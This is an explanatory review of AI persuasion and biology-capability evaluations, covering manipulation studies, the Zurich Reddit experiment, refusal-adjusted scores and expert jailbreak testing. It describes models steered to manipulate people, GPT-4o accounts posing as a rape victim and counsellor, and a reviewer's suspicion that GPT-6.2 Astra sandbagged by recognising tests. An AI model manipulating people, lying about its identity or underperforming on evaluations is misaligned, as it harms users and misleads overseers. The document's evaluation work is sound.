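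The first test used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give an award to any reply that changes it. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, then had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators graded the replies from 1 to 5. From 3,000 of these grades, OpenAI calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model reply was rated higher than a randomly chosen human one, and called this a percentile.

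For the second test, raters read two short political messages by different models, as if on social media, and picked the more persuasive one.

In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has an imaginary $100 and instructions to use it rationally. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without realising this is the aim. The model loses if GPT-4o can identify the word afterwards.

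| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview without safeguards | o1-preview with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile against Reddit replies | 78.1 | 75.7 | 81.8 |
| Political messages that raters preferred to GPT-4o's | – | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| Conversations in which GPT-4o paid | 1.1% | 25.8% | 11.6% |
| Codeword games won | 26.2% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

Better reasoning hardly affected the writing scores but greatly improved the game scores, possibly because a game, unlike a single message, rewards planning over several turns. But GPT-4o was the target in both games, and a trick that works on GPT-4o may not work on a person. In the writing tests, people judged someone else's argument, but OpenAI did not ask whether they had changed their own minds.

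The final o1 had similar results, according to OpenAI's December card. It scored in the 80th to 90th percentile range on the Reddit test, as did GPT-4o. Raters preferred political messages from the version of o1 without safeguards to those from an updated GPT-4o 47.1% of the time. The version with safeguards refused to write them. In the payment game, o1 with safeguards got money in 27% of conversations but took only 4% of the total available. This works out at about $15 per payment, compared with about $28 for o1-preview with safeguards. Because o1 succeeded more often but took less each time, either model could be considered the more effective manipulator.

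OpenAI rated both models medium for persuasion because their arguments were about as persuasive as human writing on the same topics, but no more persuasive than the best of it. This was a reasonable reading of the first test. It is less clear how these tests could ever have justified a high rating, which OpenAI had defined as the persuasive power of someone who changes opinion across a country. Even a score above the 95th percentile on the Reddit test, which OpenAI counted as clearly superhuman, would only have shown that a model is very good at writing Reddit replies.

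### The design of Google DeepMind's study

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

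- **Explicit steering:** the participant chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- **Control:** the participant turned over information cards and did not talk to a model.

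The first group represents someone deliberately setting up a model to manipulate people, and the second represents an ordinary-looking instruction to promote something. Because the cards were also one-sided, the study measured how much a conversation adds to the effect of reading biased material.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges, after which participants gave their opinion again. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint of the scale towards the model's goal. They counted it as strengthened if a participant who already leaned that way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, the belief of someone who began at 40 and talked to a model arguing against the policy counted as strengthened if they finished at 20 or below.

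Participants then had a chance to act on their opinion, first in principle and then with money:

| Subject | Opinion measured | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Signing a petition | Donating part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group |
| Finance | Division of an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Asking to see a financial adviser | Investing a further bonus of about $1 |
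| Health | Preference between two food supplements | Asking to see a health adviser | Giving up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed their choices were real. The researchers explained the deception at the end with a video and a compulsory quiz. These choices are better evidence than survey answers, because someone who wants to please the researchers can move a survey slider without consequences.

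### Results by subject and country

Akbulut and colleagues reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the policy studies, 174 people in the card group flipped and 379 did not, for odds of 0.46. With non-explicit steering, 232 flipped and 276 did not, for odds of 0.84. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83, where 1 would mean that the model and the cards did equally well. Overall, 31% of people flipped after reading the cards and 46% after talking to the model.

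| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | Explicit | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | Explicit | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
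| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

The model had the largest effect in finance. With explicit steering, 65% of those who had favoured the other fund switched, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. Explicit steering also led more people to invest the extra bonus, 62% compared with 52% after the cards. On public policy, more people signed petitions, but the rise in donations from 12% to 15% was small enough to be due to chance.

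On health topics, the model that was not told to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The researchers suggest that Gemini's built-in health safeguards made it duller to talk to. Participants in this group rated how knowledgeable it was at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy. The health cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

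The comparison depends heavily on how persuasive the cards are. In health, 59% of eligible participants strengthened their belief with explicit steering, compared with 58% who saw the cards without any AI, so the odds ratio was close to 1. In finance, the figures were 49% and 17%, and the odds ratio was nearly 5. A developer could get a reassuring result by writing better cards, so readers need the raw percentages as well as the ratios.

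Results also differed by country on every measure in every subject. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only five. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit in principle and with money, though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

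Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model in the countries where people will use it. The advice is sensible, but these comparisons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Because they combine the card group with the two AI groups, they show that people in different countries responded differently to the tasks as a whole, but not that the model's added effect was larger in one country than in another. The materials also differed, with Indian participants considering farm subsidies, for example, and British participants considering tax breaks for private schools.

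### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

The study measures separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds. To measure attempts, another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, casting doubt on people's surroundings (such as the news media), casting doubt on their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% of replies without it.

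The explicitly steered model used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies. Yet it flipped the policy beliefs of about 49% of participants, compared with 46% for the other version, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had hoped that developers could count tactics before release as a cheap substitute for testing on people if the two measures moved together, but these results suggest that they cannot.

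Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change participants' beliefs and behaviour in the model's favour, while those in which it maligned a group or cast doubt on people's surroundings were more likely to change beliefs. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. The appeals to fear or guilt may not have caused the failures, because the model may have turned to them when it was already failing to convince someone.

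A simpler explanation is that ordinary argument caused most of the changes in belief. The study counts every change as a success, whether it came from a manipulative tactic or a good reason, and both versions of the model could give reasons. The study is therefore a better test of persuasion than of manipulation.

The tactics are also difficult to count. The AI judge was 95% accurate on clear examples chosen by experts, but it agreed with human labels on only 57% of harder cases. On a small sample of these harder cases, experts agreed only weakly with the AI judge and even less with laypeople, so the difficulty is partly that people disagree about what counts as manipulation.

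How often a model tries to manipulate people still matters, because trying to manipulate someone is a way of treating them badly even when it fails, and because participants may not notice. On policy, participants who talked to a model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate rated it 3.70 out of 5 for providing a balanced and objective perspective, compared with 3.50 from those who talked to the explicitly manipulative version.

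### What makes AI persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and others, investigated what makes models persuasive. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise the findings, the number of facts in the model's replies mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored its arguments to the person. Other researchers, who defined personalisation differently, had found in 2024 that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles worked significantly better, so the question of personalisation is not settled.

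If models persuade best by supplying a lot of information, a tester who asks for an emotional or personalised appeal may underestimate how persuasive the model is. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI models to use this information-heavy approach in all three experiments on political attitudes.

The 2026 study compared AI with people skilled at persuasion. Earlier comparisons had mostly found AI and people about equally persuasive. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, cites a 2024 Anthropic benchmark on which Claude 3 roughly matched human writers, and a 2025 analysis of seven studies that found no significant difference.

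Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy statements from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

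| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with control, in points | AI's further advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

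Among the human experts, the tournament winners were the top tenth of 1,154 entrants, and the debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual human persuader in the first two studies had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Of the people who initially disagreed, 48% agreed after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups.

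For the second study, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers then slowed the AI down. Debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Simply asking the models for shorter messages did not work well, because some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore reset the requested length each day with the formula

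ℓ = (*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

where *E* is the target average, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the data already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through and the target was 51, the next request would be for (51 − 30) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words.

When the AI replied at human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

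This is good evidence that the AI won by supplying more information, although slowing it down changed more than the number of claims. The accuracy result is more worrying, because participants could hardly tell who was misleading them, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A model can mislead people without using fear or guilt if it makes false claims faster than they can check them, and a count of emotional tactics would miss this.

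The setting also favoured the AI. Participants could not paste text, which stopped the debaters from using AI or prepared arguments, and they could not type while waiting for a reply. The result might be different in speech or between friends.

### The canvassers, as differences and as ratios

The canvassers are the most realistic comparison because persuading strangers is their job. Those in the third study had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They changed people's agreement by 6.9 points, while the AI changed it by 12.8 points, about 1.9 times as much.

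In the fourth study, canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise money for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore describe the AI as more than three times as effective.

The AI's lead of 14.7p (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p) is a more reliable figure than the ratio. The ratio divides by the canvassers' effect, which could plausibly be anything from 1.5p to 11.6p. If the lead stayed at 14.7p, the ratio would be almost 11 at the low end of that range and 2.3 at the high end.

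The ratio also compares the extra money each group gave over the control group, not the total. If the control group gave 30p on average, the canvassers' group would have given 36.6p and the AI's group 51.3p, which is 1.4 times as much. A charity choosing between canvassers and the AI would care about the extra money, but a reader who sees "three times" might easily think the AI raised three times as much in total.

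Most of the effect on attitudes had faded when 2,782 participants from the first three studies rated their agreement again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The fundraising participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the study did not test this.

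### Laboratory results and the wider world

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, accepts that AI beat the experts in these experiments but doubts that it is better at persuasion in general. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, attracting attention and influencing large groups, and estimates that current AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at it. Linch argues that if AI were better than professionals, its effects should be much more visible than they are. Linch gives this overall impression more weight than the experiments, but admits moderate uncertainty.

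Linch also objects that donating a fraction of a pound may reveal little about real donations. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a much easier decision, and may not require the skills that matter when someone hesitates over a larger sum.

Hackenburg and colleagues recognise several of these limits. Messaging platforms can block accounts, people may learn to dismiss arguments from AI, and few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. How many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. If 1% of a country's adults had such a conversation and the effects matched those in the study, average agreement across the country would be about 0.13 points higher at first and 0.02 points higher several months later.

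That calculation helps explain how an AI could be an excellent persuader in conversation and still have little visible effect on a country. It also weakens Linch's inference from real-world effects to the model's skill, because the limit may be access to people rather than skill. Successful covert persuasion would also be hard to see. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports, including one from Anthropic in September 2026, that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. Before a release, a developer can measure the model's skill but can only guess how many people others will use it to reach.

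Linch also thinks laboratory tests may underestimate AI, and gives an experiment by University of Zurich researchers as an example. They used GPT-4o to run anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the forum OpenAI had used for its test, and argued with real users who did not know they were talking to an AI. The accounts seem to have ranked around the 98th percentile for changing minds, compared with the 78th for GPT-4o in OpenAI's test.

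The two percentiles are not directly comparable because OpenAI's evaluators graded arguments about someone else's opinion, while users in the Zurich experiment were defending their own. OpenAI also compared its models with human replies that had already proved persuasive, which is a harder standard than the average user's replies. The gap may come from the scoring as much as from the model's freedom to do whatever worked.

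The AI used that freedom to lie about who was speaking, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The users had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and some may have sympathised with suffering the AI had made up. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. In Google DeepMind's study, by contrast, participants knew they were in a study and learned about the deception when it ended.

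Linch calls the experiment unethical but argues that this makes it more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will not follow ethical rules either. This is a fair point, but it does not give developers a method they can use. It also means that results from studies that use consenting adults and small bonuses should count as a lower estimate of what a dishonest operator could achieve.

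### What developers now report

Google has the most developed public programme. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed harmful manipulation as one of four main risk areas. Akbulut and colleagues later published the methods behind the report's results, along with figures for more subjects and countries. Google DeepMind (2026) said it bases its manipulation testing on these evaluations.

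Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also includes manipulation among its framework areas. According to a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the report, Google could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological information and the ability to evade human oversight. The summary does not mention manipulation, which suggests that Google did not think the model was close to its critical level for manipulation. Outsiders would find this hard to check because the threshold is so vague. Mowshowitz complained more generally that he often could not tell what the report's scores meant.

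xAI, which develops the Grok models, also tests for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on it alongside those on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025, so it has not rated its later GPT models on the scale where o1 scored medium, even though their reasoning has improved a great deal. Its 2026 governance framework also sets no levels for manipulation. Anthropic's 2024 benchmark for Claude is now very old, and the fundraising study of Claude Opus 4.6 came from outside researchers after the model's release.

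Outside tests can also compare the companies' models directly. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how often models agree to attempt persuasion. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models did so almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and less often on plainly harmful topics. GPT and Claude have since improved, while Gemini has become worse. A Gemini model can do badly on this test and still be below Google's critical level, because that level depends on how much a model can change people's beliefs and behaviour, which this test does not measure.

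## Testing scientific capability, 2025 to 2026

The scientists who tested o1 in 2024 mostly wrote down their impressions of how well it planned experiments. Over the next two years, testers added scores and controlled trials. The most direct tests need human participants, as they do for persuasion, and tests of laboratory skills also need a laboratory.

### Expert probing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

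Before it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to try potentially dangerous biological tasks on a helpful-only version of the model. Each expert spent three to five hours with it, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Some tasks only required the model to answer questions, while others required it to operate software. The experts then filled in a survey about how well the model did, how much it would help people with different levels of training, and how it compared with other models and resources.

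OpenAI later said it wanted to know whether the model could bring "a motivated novice materially closer to competent execution". The experts therefore had to distinguish real help with a particular step from a summary that only sounded useful.

The experts gave the model an average success rating of about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. It answered questions roughly as well as a specialist but did worse at carrying out tasks, perhaps because of incomplete answers and technical faults. They thought that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would gain most, because they already had laboratory experience and judgement. Less experienced users would still need practical skills, and even a semi-experienced person could lose months of work and thousands of dollars because of the model's mistakes.

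The survey's ratings were impressions expressed as numbers. The panel worked for 21 to 35 hours in total, on tasks its members chose themselves, and they estimated how much help novices would get. An expert may correct a wrong quantity without much thought, and so overrate an answer that would mislead a beginner. She may also underrate an explanation she doesn't need herself.

Eight staff members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also tested ChatGPT Agent. Its behaviour apparently changed during two of their tests. It began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through long series of searches and calculations, and it scored below o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. If every question were equally hard, a model no better than o3 would get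 four or more right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually failed, which favours any other model. The gain was probably real, because the agent was built to search many sources, but ten questions are too few to measure its size.

According to OpenAI's 2025 post, the company arranged a similar expert panel for GPT-5, which it released that August. The table of biological and chemical evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does not list the panel. Much of the expert biology work described in the card involved attacking safeguards. For example, 19 people with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks and reported 46. OpenAI judged that three contained information specific enough to be practically useful for weapons, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.

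### A first test on novices

OpenAI also tested ChatGPT Agent with the kind of users it was most worried about. It recruited contractors with backgrounds in science and engineering but not in biology, and gave them at least a day to get used to the agent. Each then took two one-hour quizzes on dangerous biological agents. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, but ChatGPT Agent for only one.

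| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| First topic | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Second topic | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If we treat the groups as independent, the agent's effect was between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 15 on the first quiz, and between a loss of 13 and a gain of 11 on the second.

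OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a difference of 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). Its tests for an effect larger than that gave p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Failing such a test does not by itself prove that an effect is small, but the same results correspond to p-values of 0.05 and 0.01 for the opposite claim, that the effect was smaller than 0.6. This is fair evidence against a large effect, though a moderate one remains possible.

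The participants used the product with its safeguards on, so their scores show how much help a novice could get from the protected product. The model might have helped them more without those safeguards.

### What question-based tests measure

Written tests are much cheaper than trials, and developers can repeat them on every model. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, some with images, about practical laboratory work, such as why an experiment failed. SecureBio says the test covers virology methods that have both legitimate and harmful uses. It leaves out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material.

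Each question describes a laboratory situation and gives four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). With six statements there are 64 possible selections, so guessing rarely works. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%.

Virologists can score about a fifth and still judge most individual statements correctly, because a question counts only if they get every statement in it right. Someone who judges each of six statements independently with 80% accuracy will get 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the questions completely right. At 90% accuracy they will get 0.9⁶, or 53%, so a modest improvement on individual statements can double the score.

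A version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested before release in April 2026 scored 52.0%, higher than any of the experts. It clearly answered these questions better than they did, though perhaps by less than the scores suggest. OpenAI's 2025 figures also need careful reading, because the company switched that year from an easier version of the test, which had a single right answer per question and on which people averaged 40%.

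The test leaves out much of what a novice would find difficult. The expert who wrote the question has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details and described them in the right vocabulary. A novice has to do all of that, judge whether the answer makes sense, and then carry it out by hand. The test also does not cover buying materials or keeping an experiment going for weeks.

Newer tests fill some of these gaps. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps of any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about realistic mistakes in each procedure, so that a model could not simply look up the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than o3 on the test. SecureBio has also built tests in which a model must write code or use biological design software. Mueller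 and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, say the aim is to test whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities, rather than only whether it knows biology.

SecureBio also still tests models through open-ended conversation. Three of its staff, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours talking to versions of GPT-5.5. They gave one version a research aim and a set of samples, and it proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished follow-up study. This is a single anecdote, but the model could not have copied the plan from a paper, and no multiple-choice question would have revealed this ability.

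### How refusals distort the scores

A model that refuses a question may still know the answer. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra refused so many of OpenAI's biology questions that the company reported both the ordinary score and an upper limit that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | OpenAI's warning threshold | Ordinary score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
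| Finding faults in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge usually gained by experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The third test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers. Whether Astra passed the threshold depends entirely on how the 16 questions it did not properly answer are scored. SecureBio instead corrects for refusals by leaving those questions out. By that method Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86%, though the questions it answered may have been easier than those it did not.

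A helpful-only model should not refuse questions, but it can score lower than the version with safety training. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5, the helpful-only version scored 42.9% on questions about human pathogens, while the version with safety training scored 53.7%. The helpful-only version of o3 also scored lower. The training that removes refusals may have damaged other abilities. If so, a helpful-only model's scores will understate the released model's abilities.

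GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task but then offered a safer alternative that included part of the solution, or kept working on the task anyway. Scoring every refusal as zero would have underestimated the model's ability and overestimated how well the safeguard worked.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

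The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They covered measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless research virus and measuring RNA. Participants learned the goal of each task but got no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

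Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the three middle tasks as their main outcome. Very few people in either group completed all three.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
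| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |

The main result is compatible with AI either reducing the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group had a higher success rate and succeeded about six days earlier. However, the difference in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly, and excluding the others can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

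Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a group that starts a task well tends to stay ahead at later steps.

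The participants' behaviour helps explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because movements are easier to learn by watching. On the DNA task, models often gave people the wrong sequences and materials. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit for work done entirely on a computer. Novices using LLMs outperformed people who had only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. Together the two studies suggest that mid-2020s models made it much easier to know what to do but helped much less with carrying it out.

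### Why newer models might do better

The null result is good evidence against a very large effect, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Success rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

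The models are also out of date. Participants mostly had o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 42% and GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 56%. Better tools may matter more than better knowledge. The models gave novices wrong DNA sequences in conversation, but that summer ChatGPT Agent got almost perfect scores on a DNA design task when it could write and run code. People have also had more time to learn how to use AI well.

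On the other hand, high test scores had already failed to predict laboratory results, so higher scores may fail too. The trial was also easier than real life in some ways, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Only a new trial with current models could settle the question, but an eight-week trial takes months to analyse, so developers will always have replaced the models by the time the results are ready. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that further laboratory studies may change its conclusions about biology.

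### Acting when a developer cannot rule out danger

Developers have to decide on safeguards before such results are available. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as its first model with High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The company reasoned that each recent model had been only slightly better than the last, but that several small improvements could add up to High capability. It gave GPT-5 the same rating a month later, mainly to prepare the organisation for more capable updates.

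Under the rule, a developer that cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold applies the safeguards that the threshold requires. The reasoning is that omitting safeguards that are needed would be much more costly than applying ones that are not. Suppose the probability that the model is over the threshold is *p*, and that if it is, the safeguards would prevent an expected loss *L*. If the safeguards cost *C*, they are worth having whenever *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*. For example, safeguards that cost $50 million and would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion are worth having if the probability is above 1%. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published any of its own.

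In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives a favourable account of the safeguards that followed. It notes that an attacker would probably have to question a model for weeks or months, which gives the developer time to detect them. In remarks quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI defended the rating against people who think models provide only what a search engine could find.

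Critics can point out that the rating did not follow from a clear change in the test results. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, by the maintainer of a website that tracks companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, notes that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had released o3 without treating it as High. If doubt justified the safeguards in July, it probably justified them for o3 too. OpenAI partly concedes this by describing its earlier models as "on the cusp" of the threshold. In OpenAI's defence, SecureBio had found that the agent's ability to combine many sources gave it some new capabilities useful to an attacker.

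The safeguards can also hinder legitimate researchers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor that OpenAI built for ChatGPT Agent caught 84% of the content it was supposed to block, but 35% of the content it flagged was flagged wrongly. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer dangerous answers, and planned to give vetted scientists a less restricted version.

No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, so the rule also depends on how much doubt a developer will tolerate. In his review of the Gemini 4 safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that all the major companies increasingly rely on such overall judgements. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He finds the decisions so far reasonable, but complains that no company will commit to anything in advance.

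OpenAI applied the same rule to Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026, and by 3 September it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. In biology, the doubt that began with ChatGPT Agent was still unresolved more than a year later, partly because testers cannot ask novices to build a biological weapon, whereas they can let a model attack real software inside a sealed network.

### Findings for the models of late 2026

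| Model | Developer's finding for biology and chemistry |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | High, but not Critical |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as reaching the lower threshold, for help with known types of weapon |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Has not crossed the higher threshold, for help with novel weapons |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Without safeguards, may be approaching the first critical level for biological information |

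Anthropic reported its finding for Opus 5.5 in the model's system card in September 2026 and its finding for Mythos 5.2 in November. The companies define their thresholds differently, so readers cannot use the table to rank the models. But all three companies take seriously the possibility that a model could help someone make a known kind of weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic have each concluded that their latest model is still below the level at which it would help create a new kind of weapon.

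OpenAI's evidence for this conclusion comes from tests of biological design, such as predicting how a change to a protein will affect its function. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three older tests and added three new ones. The model stayed below the Critical threshold on all four current tests. OpenAI describes design as one of several obstacles to creating a new threat. Another is having good ideas, which is harder to test.

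GPT-6.2 Astra's results in November were mixed, according to Mowshowitz's review of its system card. Its scores fell slightly on the tests for the High threshold and rose slightly on those for Critical. The outside evaluators Sequitur Research and SecureBio found large improvements and a mix of gains and losses, respectively. Two leading experts judged the model weak overall at coming up with threats. Yet OpenAI's launch announcement called it the best model in the world for scientists, citing, among other things, a record score on a test of interpreting real biological data.

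The tests may measure different skills, or the model may be refusing more often. Mowshowitz thinks the most likely explanation is that the model recognised the tests and tried less hard, which would be a form of sandbagging. He doubts that it deserves a Critical rating in biology but is not confident that it doesn't. A literal reading of the "cannot rule out" rule might then require Critical safeguards. OpenAI did not apply them, but it has begun developing four detailed scenarios to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold.

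### The attack on HAWK

Biology and chemistry are the only sciences with their own place on most developers' lists, but mathematics can also affect security. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures. These signatures let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

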